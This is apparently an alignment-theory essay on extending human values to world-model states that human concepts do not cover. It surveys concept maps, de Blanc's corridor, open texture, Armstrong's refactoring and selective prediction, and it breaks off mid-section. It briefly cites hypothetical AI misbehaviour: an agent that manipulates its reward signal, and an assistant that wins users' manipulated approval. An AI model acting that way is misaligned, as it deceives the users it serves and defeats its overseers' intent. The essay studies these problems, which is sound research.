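# What can be said about human values in states that human concepts do not cover

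## How values pass through a concept map, and where the map ends

To plan, an agent needs a world model and a utility function. The world model is a set of states the world might be in, with rules for how each available action changes them. The utility function gives every state a number for how good it is, and the agent picks the action whose likely results have the highest average utility. People hold their values over states described in human concepts, such as "the patient recovered" or "the forest is still standing". An advanced AI learns its world model from data, and its states may be much finer than human ones, or divide the world differently. To act on human values, the AI must therefore translate them into its own model, but some states in that model may match nothing that human concepts describe. Researchers have proposed several ways to handle such states. The AI might make no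 claim about their value, leave the matter to a human, or keep its concepts close to familiar cases. It might also extend known values by similarity or simplicity, or work out what the human would conclude after ideal reflection.

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, described an agent that models the world with classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which depends on the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model, its basic objects may not include atoms, in which case the goal no longer refers to anything the agent can compute. The goal could instead be defined over the agent's sensory inputs, which stay the same whatever model it uses. De Blanc rejected this solution because an agent's builders care about changes in the environment, and a reward signal is only a proxy for those changes, which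 the agent may learn to manipulate.

An agent without a translation keeps acting. *Ontology identification problem*, an article in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, describes a hypothetical agent built to maximize diamond, defined as carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms. The agent can consider only universes made of classical atoms. When it sees the evidence for quantum physics, it concludes that it lives inside an enormous computer, made of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics. It then tries to make diamonds in the universe outside the simulation, and we can't predict what it would do in ours.

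### The concept map

The theory of causal abstraction offers a test for whether a translation is good. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) defines a causal model as a set of variables, each with a mechanism that computes its value from other variables. To intervene on the model is to override a mechanism, for example by holding one variable at a fixed value, and then run the model again. A coarse model is a sound abstraction of a fine one if intervening on the fine model, running it and translating the result gives the same answer as translating the intervention first and then running the coarse model.

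For a planning agent, the interventions are its actions. Write F(s, a) for the state that the AI's model predicts after action a in state s, and G(h, a) for the state that the human's model predicts after the same action in human-level state h. A concept map is a function t from AI states to human-level states for which

t(F(s, a)) = G(t(s), a).

Acting and then mapping gives the same result as mapping and then acting. In *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, Lorenz and Tull (2026) call an equation of this form the fundamental rule of abstraction. They add that the field has not agreed on which of several related definitions suits which purpose. Their examples include the relation between the microscopic and thermodynamic descriptions of a gas.

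Actions may need translating too. In *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017), Rubenstein and colleagues replace a block of small-scale variables with its average. Setting every variable in the block and then averaging has the same effect as setting the average directly, but this holds only for interventions on the whole block. In *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018), Beckers and Halpern group individual votes into totals and point out that an intervention on one voter has no clear counterpart among the totals.

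Value transfer uses a concept map t to assign human values to the AI's states by composition. If U is the human's utility function over human-level states, the AI state s receives the value U(t(s)), so nobody has to inspect the AI's states one by one. Because t preserves the effects of actions, the AI can also plan in its own, more accurate model and still pursue what the human values.

Accounts of abstraction differ on whether a map like t must cover every state. Beckers and Halpern required the component maps of an abstraction to be defined everywhere. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, dropped that requirement, and the 2025 account by Geiger, Harding and Icard also lets the map be partial. A small example from the 2025 account shows why the map might be partial. In it, a hand-built neural network implements a logic circuit for comparing pairs of inputs. For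 the first pair, one hidden unit computes the first input minus the second, another computes the reverse, and each replaces negative results with zero. The two units are equal exactly when the inputs are, so "the units are equal" maps to the circuit's "the inputs match". But the network accepts any real number as an input, while the circuit accepts only 0 and 1, so a network state with an input of 0.5 has no corresponding circuit state.

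A state is covered if a valid concept map exists for it, and uncovered otherwise. *Causal Abstraction* includes a convention that sends all undefined points to a special element, ⊥, but U assigns no number to ⊥. An extension is any assignment of values to uncovered states that leaves the values of covered states unchanged. Human and AI vocabularies seem likely to overlap to some extent, though nothing guarantees that they overlap completely. The theory of natural latents, which are quantities that differently built minds would both find worth tracking, attempts to explain this overlap.

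A valid concept map must do more than satisfy the equation, because too many maps satisfy it. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that, under mild assumptions, any neural network can be mapped to any algorithm if the map may be arbitrarily complex. It also reported maps that passed the intervention test perfectly on language models with random, untrained weights, which could not do the task. An unrestricted search for a concept map would therefore always succeed, so its success would tell us nothing about the network.

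Every valid map must pass the intervention test, but some invalid maps pass it too. Restricting the search to simple maps helps but does not rule these out. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta, adds two-digit numbers. They looked for a "carry the one" variable inside the network and found a linear map, only slightly more flexible than a rotation of the network's internal coordinates, that seemed to locate it. A successful intervention copies the carry value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, into 27 + 64 and makes the model answer 81 instead of 91. But when they deleted the two dimensions that the map had picked out, the model's accuracy fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent, so it had apparently been adding without them. The map had combined two unrelated directions, one that happened to separate sums with a carry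 from sums without, and one that happened to shift the answer by ten. A map for "the patient recovered" could go wrong in the same way, and value transfer would then attach human values to a quantity that the AI does not use in its own predictions.

### De Blanc's corridor

De Blanc's paper contains an early worked attempt to compute a translation between two models from their structure alone. The programmers understand an old model, O₀, and have defined a utility function over its states. The agent now believes a new model, O₁. Both models are finite, and in each the agent chooses an action at every step. The model then moves to a hidden state with probabilities that depend on the action and the previous state, and the agent receives an observation that depends on the new state.

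The translation φ runs from new states to old ones and is stochastic: each new state receives a probability distribution over old states. Composing it with the utility function gives each new state the average utility of the old states it might correspond to. To choose φ, de Blanc added a second map, φ⁻¹, in the opposite direction (it need not be a true inverse) and asked that each model be able to simulate the other. Take a new state, translate it into the old model, predict the effect of an action there and translate back. The result should match what the new model predicts directly, and the observations should match as well. De Blanc measured the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions agree and grows as the second gives less probability to what the first makes likely. The pair φ and φ⁻¹ should minimize the sum

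Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹),

where Tˣ is a model's table of transition probabilities for action x and A is its table of observation probabilities. (The printed formula has an extra factor in the two observation terms. The matrix sizes rule it out, and de Blanc's prose describes the version above.)

The test case is an agent in a corridor that it believes has four locations in a row. The agent can step left or right, stays put if it walks into an end wall, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, which has utility 1; every other location has utility 0. The agent then learns that the corridor has five locations. De Blanc ran a simple hill-climbing search, which makes small improvements from a random start, and kept the best of ten runs.

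| Location in the new model | Location in the old model | Transferred utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 with probability 0.503, 3 with probability 0.496 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 |

The agent should still walk to the right end, as most people would expect. De Blanc also observed that translating a state there and back nearly recovers it. That overstates the result for the middle location, since the round trip returns to it with probability 0.276.

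The trouble in the middle would arise with any search method, because no map from the five-location corridor to the four-location one can satisfy the concept-map equation exactly. The ends must map to the ends, because only there does a step toward the wall change nothing. New location 4 is three steps to the right of the left end, so it should map to old location 4, but it is also one step to the left of the right end, so it should map to old location 3. De Blanc's method returns the least bad compromise, which still leads to wrong predictions. An agent in the middle that maps first and then steps right in the old model expects to reach the goal with probability about one half, when in fact it will be one step short.

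Schooltink and Zennaro (2026), in *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings*, quantify such failures by comparing the result of abstracting first and then evaluating with the result of evaluating first and then abstracting. The error is the largest distance between the two results over all the questions one might ask of the coarse model. An error of zero means the abstraction is exact. In practice someone has to decide how much error to tolerate, and that threshold determines which states count as covered.

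De Blanc's φ gives every new state a value, however poorly the state fits the old ones, because every column of the matrix holds a probability distribution. This does no harm in the corridor, where old locations 2 and 3 are both worth 0. But if location 3 were worth 10, the middle location would receive 4.96, even though no person ever judged any location to be worth about 5. The number is an artifact of a search for the best fit between two transition tables.

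De Blanc called the method ad hoc and intractable for large models, and closed with another way to pose the problem, which is to use one model instead of two and "only give utilities for some states of the model". The agent should then generalize the utility function to the remaining states, though De Blanc proposed no rule for doing so.

### A partial map in a working network

An experiment on a small language model gives some evidence about whether partial maps are normal or rare outside toy corridors. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers, X, Y and Z, each between 1 and 10. There are 1,000 possible inputs, and the trained network answers correctly. To find out how it does this, they wrote down the ways a person might do the sum, such as adding X and Y first and then Z,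 or adding Y and Z first and then X. Each is a human-level model with one intermediate quantity.

To test such a model, they ran the network on two sums and swapped the intermediate quantity. Suppose the hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers before adding the third. The intermediate sum is 6 for 4 + 2 + 8 and 12 for 3 + 9 + 7, so replacing the 6 with the 12 should change the first answer from 14 to 20.

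 The authors located a candidate for that quantity in a 256-dimensional slice of the network's internal activity, copied its contents from one run into the other, and checked whether the network's answer changed as predicted. The share of swaps that succeed is the interchange accuracy. (Pîslar and her co-authors call it faithfulness, a word that has a different meaning below.)

The network kept the three numbers separate up to the fourth of its twelve layers. By layer 11, only their total remained. Between those layers, no single human-level model fitted every input. The authors ask how to interpret a model that passes 70 percent of its tests, since such a model might be mostly right or thoroughly misleading about the network.

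They used several models instead of requiring one to fit every input. For each candidate model, an algorithm collects as many inputs as it can while keeping interchange accuracy on that collection above a chosen threshold. It assigns the largest collection to its model, removes those inputs and repeats. Inputs that no candidate fits go to a trivial model, which maps the three numbers directly to their sum. This model is always accurate because it specifies no intermediate steps. The strength of the combined description is the share of inputs assigned to the other models.

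Models tend to explain fewer inputs when they are required to be more accurate. In layer 7 of the adding network, combinations of models explained more inputs than single models did at accuracy thresholds between 0.9 and 1, but not at 0.8. A second task, working out the truth value of short logical expressions, had only 64 possible inputs. At perfect accuracy, single models covered at most half of the inputs, while two of the combinations covered 75 and 88 percent. At a threshold of 0.8, every model covered all 64 inputs.

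Even in a network trained on one tiny task, with a human-level solution known in advance, the best of these exact descriptions left about an eighth of the inputs uncovered. Coverage grew when the researchers supplied more concepts or tolerated more error, but tolerating error is risky for values. At a threshold of 0.8, up to one swap in five may go against the human-level model, and value transfer would still treat those inputs as understood. The experiment also concerns a network's internal steps, whereas a planning AI would have states of the world, and the researchers searched only linear slices of the network for quantities on a short list. Another search might cover some of the leftover inputs, so calling a state "uncovered" means in practice that nobody has found a valid map for it.

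### Three criteria and a running example

A procedure for dealing with uncovered states can be judged by three criteria, and it can meet one while failing another. Safety depends on how bad the worst outcomes permitted by the procedure are. Competitiveness is how much useful performance the procedure keeps, compared with a system that does not use it. An AI that switches itself off at the first unfamiliar state is fairly safe but uncompetitive, because it does little work, and its owners will be tempted to replace it with one that carries on. Faithfulness is how far the values acted on are the human's own, and not by-products of the procedure. The 4.96 in the altered corridor is unfaithful even if acting on it turns out to be harmless.

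All of the procedures also require that the AI, or whoever oversees it, has recognized the uncovered states as uncovered. The discussion from here on assumes that this has happened, which is a large assumption. Arbital's article leaves open how an agent would identify the edge cases it ought to ask about, and the spurious carry variable in Llama shows that a bad map can look like a good one. Where recognition fails, the AI applies value transfer to states that it does not fit and never uses the procedures for uncovered states.

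Suppose a human values only one thing, that a certain person survives. The AI's finer model splits "the person survives" into three features: the person has the same body, keeps their memories, and has unbroken awareness. Each feature can be present or absent, so there are eight possible states. The human has met only two of these states. They value the one with all three features at 10 and the one with none at 0.

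| Same body | Memories kept | Unbroken awareness | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 10 |
| yes | yes | no | uncovered |
| yes | no | yes | uncovered |
| no | yes | yes | uncovered |
| yes | no | no | uncovered |
| no | yes | no | uncovered |
| no | no | yes | uncovered |
| no | no | no | 0 |

The six mixed states are uncovered because they break the concept-map equation; being unfamiliar would not be enough. In the human's model, a person who has survived still has the old scar on their hand and still remembers their wedding, and a person who has not survived has neither. Someone moved to a new body with their memories intact would remember the wedding but lack the scar. Neither human-level state predicts that combination, so neither can serve as the translation.

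Arbital's article describes a similar real case. People are used to valuing whole human minds, but a chimpanzee has only some parts of such a mind, such as means-end reasoning and empathy, and lacks others, such as recursive language. Knowing all the facts about its brain would not settle how much to care about it.

The AI must choose between two options on the human's behalf. Option A might be a risky operation that produces the full state, with all three features, with probability 0.6 and the empty state, with none, with probability 0.4. Human concepts cover both states, so value transfer gives the option a value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. Option B is certain to move the person into a new body with their memories and awareness intact. This result is the fourth row of the table, and value transfer gives no number for it.

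Option B is better than Option A if the missing number, v, is above 6, and worse if v is below 6. An extension only has to keep the 10 and the 0 unchanged, so it can put any number in that row. One extension counts the features and gives v = 6⅔, which favors Option B. Another requires the original body and gives v = 0, which favors Option A. If both extensions are reasonable, the concept "the person survives" has splintered.

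## Whether uncovered states have a human value at all

Two reasonable extensions disagree about the person moved into a new body, and the AI's next step should depend on why. The human may already have a view that the AI has not learned. Human concepts and attitudes may leave the matter open, so there is no view to learn. Or the question may assume something false.

### Three kinds of gap

An unexpressed value exists before anyone asks about it. In John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem*, an AI shows a person pictures of two possible worlds and asks for a ranking. A genocide is taking place in an obscure country in one of them, but the pictures don't draw attention to it, so the person ranks the worlds about equally, even though they would prefer the world without the genocide. De Font-Reaulx's *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* calls the general difficulty the value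 generalization problem. People care about much more than their actions can show, so an AI must predict the rest from a limited sample. The human in the running example might be certain that a new body makes no difference but never have mentioned it. The missing value v is then 10, and an AI that acts on 0 has made a factual mistake about the human, which a good question would have exposed.

A value is undetermined if nothing the human has thought, said or done fixes it, and no further fact about the operation would fix it either. In that case no number is correct, and the AI would be wrong to present one as the human's own. Asking the human might still produce an answer, but the answer would create a value where there was none, and asking in a different way might have created a different one.

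A question that rests on a false presupposition is itself faulty. Suppose the human wants whichever option keeps the person's soul in place, but there are no souls. The AI can go wrong by trying to answer which option does that, or by concluding that the human no longer cares what happens.

Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* argues against the second error by imagining that people valued warmth for its own sake and then learned that heat is the disordered motion of particles. They might decide that real heat does not exist and stop caring about it, or value the motion as they had valued the heat. Both responses are consistent, so consistency gives no reason to prefer either, and the claim that nothing valuable is left is a value judgment rather than a conclusion of physics. Arbital recommends the second response as a default, so that when X turns out to be made of Y, Y takes X's place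 in the utility function.

The default helps less when the old concept covered two things. In Arbital's example, people valued the heat of chili peppers and the heat of fireplaces as one kind of warmth. Once they learn how different the two are, they might go on valuing both or change their minds about one. Correcting a false presupposition can therefore leave a value undetermined. "Did the person survive?" may be a question of this sort, since it assumes that body, memories and awareness stay together.

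### Open texture

In 1945, the philosopher Friedrich Waismann gave a reason to expect undetermined cases, and he called it open texture. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) defines a word as having open texture if there could be an object for which neither the word's established use nor any non-linguistic fact determines whether the word applies. Waismann imagined a cat that grew to a gigantic size, or that came back to life after dying. One could call it a cat with extraordinary properties or a new species. Past use of "cat" supports neither answer, because nobody had needed to decide.

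The philosopher Simon Blackburn's example, "mother", is closer to the running example. The woman who produced the egg, the woman who carried the pregnancy and the woman who raised the child were once normally the same person. Reproductive medicine can separate these roles, and Blackburn thinks it fruitless to ask which woman is then the "real" mother. Shapiro and Roberts attribute the problem to a failed presupposition that the roles go together. Speakers can easily repair the word by deciding the new cases, letting it take on several senses, or coining terms such as "gestational mother", but they would not then be reporting what "mother" already meant.

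Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. A vague word such as "heap" or "pink" has doubtful cases in everyday use, and a more precise rule can remove them. We could agree, for example, to call a man tall if he is at least 1.835 meters tall. Such a rule cannot remove open texture, because nobody knows where the next doubt will come from. Imocrante and Zanetti (2020), in *Why Open Texture?*, repeat an example about the word "bald". Even after speakers settle how little hair makes someone bald, they would not know whether to call a person bald who has two heads and hair on only one. The human in the running example could likewise specify how many memories a survivor must keep and still have no answer about whether a person survives when a machine makes two copies of them.

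Shapiro (2025), in *Semantic indeterminacy, concept sharpening, and set theories*, concedes that the usual definition of open texture may not separate it from ordinary borderline cases. The difference, he suggests, is that cases of open texture typically arise unexpectedly, from a thought experiment or a new context. He also finds open texture in mathematics, which Waismann had thought was free of it. Leonhard Euler noticed that the number of corners of a polyhedron, minus the number of edges, plus the number of faces, is 2. A solid shaped like a picture frame breaks this rule, and nothing in the earlier use of "polyhedron" determined whether such a solid was one. Some mathematicians excluded it, while others admitted it and looked for a more general theorem, and Shapiro judges both choices fruitful.

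That standard is dangerous for values. A mathematician may well prefer the definition that yields better theorems, but an AI that used the same freedom to pick the extension of human values that made its planning easiest would sacrifice faithfulness to those values.

Shapiro treats conflicts between principles separately from open texture. People once held both that a whole is larger than any of its parts and that two collections are the same size if their members can be paired off one to one. These principles conflict for infinite collections, because the even numbers are only part of the whole numbers, yet the two collections can be paired off. The old concept gives too many answers here, rather than none as in cases of open texture. Similarly, someone might believe both that keeping their memories is enough for survival and that keeping their body is necessary for it. They would have to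 give up one of these beliefs if a new body had their old memories.

Ben-Yami (2025), in *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture*, traces the idea of open texture to Ludwig Wittgenstein, whose drafts Waismann had seen, and prefers Wittgenstein's version. He objects, for example, that Waismann did not properly separate questions of meaning from questions of knowledge. Whether the animal next door will later grow to a gigantic size is a question of knowledge, but whether it would then still be a cat is a question of meaning. An AI that confuses the two may keep asking the human unanswerable questions, or give up on answerable ones.

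Ben-Yami also objects that Waismann seems to think only definitions can set a concept's boundaries. If habits and reactions set them too, the human may have a settled attitude to a new body without being able to state a rule for it. The lack of a definition is therefore weak evidence that a value is undetermined. Vecht (2020) reports in *Open texture clarified* that there is no consensus on which concepts are open, so the AI cannot simply look this up.

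### Can reference settle the matter?

The American philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed a theory on which a word can correctly apply to something without any of its users knowing that it does. On this theory, people introduce a word like "gold" by pointing, in effect, at some samples and naming that kind of thing. The word then applies to whatever shares the samples' inner nature, which for gold is having atomic number 79. Scientists may discover this nature long after the word is introduced. Putnam imagined a distant planet, Twin Earth, with a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. He concluded that the liquid would not be water, even if nobody alive could tell the difference.

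If "the person survives" worked like "water", the new-body case would already have an answer. The AI could find it by working out what ordinary survivors have in common and checking whether the person in the new body has it. Much of what looks undetermined would also have an answer, which we just don't know.

The theory has trouble even in chemistry. Schloeder's *Do Kind Terms Denote Kinds?* examines the discovery of isotopes, which are forms of an element that behave alike chemically but differ in weight. In 1913 the chemist Frederick Soddy discussed Radium G, a product of radioactive decay that nobody could chemically separate from lead. Its calculated weight was 206.0, against 207.1 for ordinary lead. Soddy predicted that such products would be lead, while his colleague Alexander Russell had called this one a different element, inseparable from lead. Chemists used both ways of speaking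 for about a decade, then settled on calling Radium G an isotope of lead, as they do today. Schloeder finds no sign that they argued over what "lead" had really meant.

A defender of Kripke and Putnam can reply that the old meaning did settle the matter and that chemists had more pressing concerns. Schloeder answers that adopting Russell's wording would then have meant discarding a truth about lead for convenience, and that a good scientist should have objected. One episode does not refute Kripke and Putnam's theory of reference, which *Natural kind terms again* (Raatikainen 2021) defends against other recent critics. Still, samples of lead had both a chemical character and a weight, and pointing at them did not determine which of the two made something lead.

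The theory applies to a word only if the samples share a hidden nature and speakers intend the word to cover whatever has that nature. Some words that matter to values seem to meet both conditions. For example, a person who wants no poison in their drinking water means to avoid whatever in fact harms the body, including chemicals that nobody has tested. Their attitude to an unknown toxin is therefore already fixed, and toxicology can show which chemicals it covers.

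"Survives" is a harder case. The brain's continued working explains why ordinary people keep both their memories and their awareness, so it is a plausible hidden nature for survival. But someone might care about the memories and not the organ that stores them, so learning what holds a cluster of features together does not show which of them a person valued. Shapiro and Roberts make the related point that classification depends on its purpose. Cooks group tomatoes with lettuce and biologists group them with oranges, and the scientific purpose does not automatically override the culinary one.

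Moral words are even less like "water". Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, describes an AI assistant trained to get users' consent, which at the time meant their explicit approval. The assistant then builds such rapport with its users that they approve things they would otherwise have refused. Their approval is explicit but manipulated, and no laboratory test can determine whether "consent" referred to explicit approval or to unmanipulated choice. *Metis AI* (2026) collects reasons to expect the same problem with norms in general. It cites the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who held that a legal concept has a core of settled meaning surrounded by a "penumbra of doubt", and W. B. Gallie, who argued that people permanently and legitimately dispute how to apply concepts such as justice and fairness.

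One version of the opposing view doesn't depend on hidden chemistry. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) draws on Ronald Dworkin, another legal philosopher, who thought that the practices serving a value can change, and can even look contradictory from outside, while the value itself stays the same. On this view, explicit approval might have been one way of serving a deeper value, such as control over one's own life, and the manipulated approval would go against that value. This seems right about some cases. Many users, if told how the assistant won them over, would say they had never wanted approval of that kind, and they would have held the deeper value all along without expressing it.

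But more than one deeper value can fit the same past practice, so two interpreters may extend that practice differently. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* proposes to guide AI systems with human decisions from many contexts and cultures. These decisions would rule out some interpretations, but the remaining ones could still imply different answers in a case unlike any of the examples. Reference and interpretation can therefore determine a human value for some uncovered states, but there is no general guarantee that they do so for all of them.

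### Refactoring and splintering

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, has formally described how a value can become undefined when a model improves. In his account, a model M has three parts. F is a set of features, such as the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. E is the set of environments, the combinations of feature values for which the model is supposed to work. Q gives the probability of some features given others.

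A new model M* = (F*, E*, Q*) is a refinement of M if it can express every environment that M can and is better by some standard, such as accuracy or simplicity. A map q sends a subset E*₀ of the new environments onto the old ones. For example, the ideal gas law treats all gases alike. The more accurate van der Waals equation adds a feature, the volume taken up by the molecules, which differs from one gas to another. The map q drops this feature, so a liter of nitrogen and a liter of oxygen map to the same environment in the old model.

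Let R be a reward function on the old model. A refactoring of R is a reward function R* on the new model for which

R*(e) = R(q(e)) for every e in E*₀.

If q is a valid concept map, this is value transfer on the covered states. The equation does not constrain R* outside E*₀, so a refactoring also extends R* to the uncovered states.

Armstrong's main example involves two kinds of object. Rubes are smooth red cubes that stay dark at night, and bleggs are furry blue eggs that glow. The old model records only color and texture, and its reward function R counts red objects. The refined model adds shape and glow. For a single object, write 1 or 0 for whether it is red, smooth, a cube and dark. Any reward of the form

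α·red + β·smooth + γ·cube + δ·dark, with α + β + γ + δ = 1,

is then a refactoring of R, because it gives every rube 1 and every blegg 0. As long as only rubes and bleggs turn up, the choice of weights makes no difference. Then a furry red cube appears that does not glow. Counting red objects gives it 1, counting smooth objects gives it 0, and the general formula gives it 1 − β.

The definition so far is too permissive, because it also allows a refactoring that counts every red object except one new rube that is ordinary in all respects. If this were allowed, even an exact copy of a familiar object would have a disputed value. Armstrong therefore considers only natural refactorings, meaning roughly the simple ones, and says that a refinement splinters R if R has no unique natural refactoring under it. More detail does not always cause splintering. If some rubes turn out to be reddish purple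 but are otherwise normal, a natural refactoring counts them along with the red ones, and their value is not disputed.

An AI that improves its model in small steps can miss a splintering. Suppose that in training every red object was a cube and every cube was red, and that the AI recorded only color. When it first applies this model to the wider world, the natural refactoring is to count red objects. When it later adds shape to the model, counting red objects still looks natural. Comparing the new model directly with the training environment would have shown that "count cubes" fitted just as well. Armstrong concludes that the AI should look for splintering relative to the training environment, because it may already have made the choice while using an intermediate model.

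The formula for rubes also applies to the running example. The body, the memories and the awareness get weights α, β and γ that add up to 1, and a state's value is 10 times the total weight of the parts it preserves. Both covered states keep their values, and the person in the new body is worth 10(1 − α). Option B is better than Option A whenever α is below 0.4, but the two covered states contain no information about α.

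Refactorings can disagree even when the human has no doubt. In one of Armstrong's examples, a robot is supposed to put one toy block on top of another but flips it over instead. Any person can see the mistake, because the preference was there all along and the training expressed it badly. More human feedback would fix this. In other cases, the refinement splinters the human's own values, as may have happened to people who once cared about "honor" and now distinguish several narrower ideas. Armstrong calls such preferences underdefined and warns that the AI needs some way to resolve the ambiguity in addition to feedback. One proposal is to ask what the human would conclude after reflection.

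### What every admissible extension agrees on

We can make some claims about an uncovered state even when its exact value is undetermined. Philosophers of language have a rule for vague words, called supervaluation, which counts a sentence as true only if it is true on every acceptable way of making the word precise. If we apply this rule to values, we can make a claim about an uncovered state only if it holds on every acceptable way of extending human values to that state.

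Some extensions use only the two familiar values, counting each mixed state either as full survival, worth 10, or as no survival, worth 0. With six mixed states, there are 2⁶ = 64 such extensions. Each mixed state is worth 10 in half of them and 0 in the other half. For any two mixed states, the first is worth more in some extensions and the second in others.

Now suppose the human accepts one further condition, that keeping more features never makes things worse. Only 18 of the 64 extensions meet it. To count them, ask which features would be enough for survival on their own:

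- If no single feature is enough, each of the three states with two features can be worth 0 or 10, which gives 2³ = 8 extensions.
- If exactly one feature is enough, the two pairs that contain it are worth 10 and the remaining pair can go either way. There are three choices of feature, so this gives 3 × 2 = 6.
- If exactly two features are enough, every pair is worth 10. This gives 3.
- If any feature is enough, every mixed state is worth 10. This gives 1.

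Option B produces a state in which the body is new but memories and awareness are intact. This state is worth 10 on 13 of the 18 extensions and 0 on the other 5, so it has no agreed value, and neither does any other mixed state.

Option B's average value across the extensions is a poor reason for an AI to choose it, because the average depends on how finely the AI's model divides the features. If the 18 extensions are treated as equally likely, Option B averages about 7.2, which is more than the 6 of Option A. If the model split unbroken awareness into two parts, 166 extensions would meet the same condition, and Option B would be worth 10 on 147 of them. Its average would rise to about 8.9, although neither the operation nor the human had changed.

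The 18 extensions also cover values between 0 and 10, because any extension that uses such values and meets the condition is a weighted average of the 18. For example, the extension that counts features, and makes Option B worth 6⅔, is an equal mixture of three others: one where any one feature is enough, one where any two are enough, and one where all three are necessary. If one option has at least as high an average utility as another on all 18, it also does on every mixture. The claim that Option B must be worth exactly 0 or exactly 10 does not extend to mixtures, because it holds on all 18 only because the exercise began with two values.

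Some options can still be compared. Suppose Option C moves the person into a new body with their memories but without unbroken awareness. Options B and C are each worth 0 on some extensions and 10 on others, but no extension that meets the condition ranks C above B. The AI can therefore say that B is at least as good as C without knowing the value of either. The condition orders six of the 15 pairs of mixed states and leaves the other nine open, such as Option B's state paired with the state that has the same body and memories but broken awareness.

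| Strength of claim | Example, for the state that Option B produces | Holds on all 64? | Holds on all 18? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact value | It is worth 10. | No | No |
| Bound | It is worth between 0 and 10. | Yes, because only 0 and 10 were allowed | Yes |
| Comparison | It is at least as good as Option C's state. | No | Yes |
| None | Nothing can be said about how it ranks against the same body and memories with broken awareness. | – | – |

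Claims are ranked by how many decisions they can settle. An exact value for one option lets us choose between it and any other option of known value. A bound lets us choose only when the other option's value lies outside the range. A lower bound of 7 for Option B would be enough to choose it over Option A, but a lower bound of 0 is not. A comparison settles only the choice between the two options it compares, but it can add information that the bounds lack, as it does for Options B and C, which have the same bounds.

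The rule is only as reliable as its conditions, and a condition on uncovered states is itself a claim about what the human values. The condition that keeping more features never makes a state worse might not hold for everyone. For example, someone might consider unbroken awareness in a stranger's body, with no memories, worse than death. For that person the condition fails, and if values can be negative, so does the lower bound of 0. The AI therefore needs evidence that the human accepts a condition, just as it would need evidence for an exact value.

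The rule also fails when the human's principles conflict. If the human insists both that memories are enough for survival and that the original body is necessary, no extension satisfies both principles. Every claim then holds on all admissible extensions, because there are none, so the rule would support both the claim that Option B is worth 10 and the claim that it is worth 0. An AI should check that at least one admissible extension exists before it applies the rule.

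Shapiro's earlier work suggests a more permissive rule. As Imocrante and Zanetti report it, when a word's meaning and the facts leave a case unsettled, competent speakers may decide it either way without error, provided they stay consistent with their other verdicts in the conversation. A person may perhaps decide in this way that a new body is fine. This does not mean that an AI may decide it for them, because the choice would then be the AI's and would be as unfaithful as if it had made up a number.

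The stricter rule leaves Options A and B unranked, but the AI still has to act. Spizzirri argues that any method that keeps several values without ranking them has this problem, because the system must eventually use some weighting anyway, choose arbitrarily or hand the decision to a human.

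## Abstaining from any value claim

If an AI cannot rank two options on every admissible extension, it can say so. Machine learning researchers call this general approach selective prediction, in which a system classifies cases but may answer "I don't know". They have proved limits on how often such a system makes mistakes and how often it declines to answer.

### Answering only when every candidate agrees

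In *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, Rivest and Sloan (1988) describe a learner that sees examples and non-examples of a concept, then produces a program that answers "yes", "no" or "I don't know" about new cases. They require the learner to be reliable, meaning that every "yes" and "no" its program gives is correct. A program that always answers "I don't know" meets this standard, so they also require the learner to be useful. With high probability, its program must answer "I don't know" for only a small fraction of cases drawn from the same source as the examples.

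Their learner keeps a list of every candidate rule that fits the examples, and its program answers only when all of those rules give the same answer. The true rule is on the list, so a unanimous answer must be right. In one of their examples, a program learns the concept of a dependent in US tax law from ordinary families. It could decline to classify an underage great-great-great-granddaughter whose intervening ancestors have all died. If the candidates are admissible extensions of human values, this method is the same as the supervaluation rule.

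A useful learner in this sense may still decline constantly once the cases come from a new source. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) therefore lets an adversary choose every case. The learner must answer accurately or say "I don't know", and it sees the right answer each time it declines. The total number of refusals must not exceed a fixed limit. With a finite list of candidates and no noise, the limit is one less than the number of candidates, because every refusal eliminates at least one.

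Even for some simple concepts, the learner may have to decline far too many times. Suppose a rule requires certain features to be present, and the learner must find out which ones. With n possible features, the learner may have to decline on the order of 2^(n/2) times, which is about a million for 40 features. Arbital's *Reliable prediction* considers using such a learner to predict a human's answers to questions. It reports that useful limits are hard to prove for anything more complicated than linear rules or a small set of candidates.

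### Rejectron

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, tolerated a few mistakes in return for a guarantee that holds however much the test cases differ from the training cases. Their setting is called PQ learning, after the probability distributions P, which produces the training cases, and Q, which produces the test cases. The learner receives n correctly labeled training cases and n unlabeled test cases. It returns a classifier h, which labels every case "yes" or "no", and a set S of cases on which to trust h. The learner rejects all cases outside S.

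Write rej(P) for the probability that a case from P lies outside S. Write err(Q) for the probability that a case from Q lies inside S and h labels it wrongly. For any P and Q, the learner must achieve

rej(P) + err(Q) ≤ ε

with probability at least 1 − δ, where ε and δ are small numbers chosen in advance. Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows.

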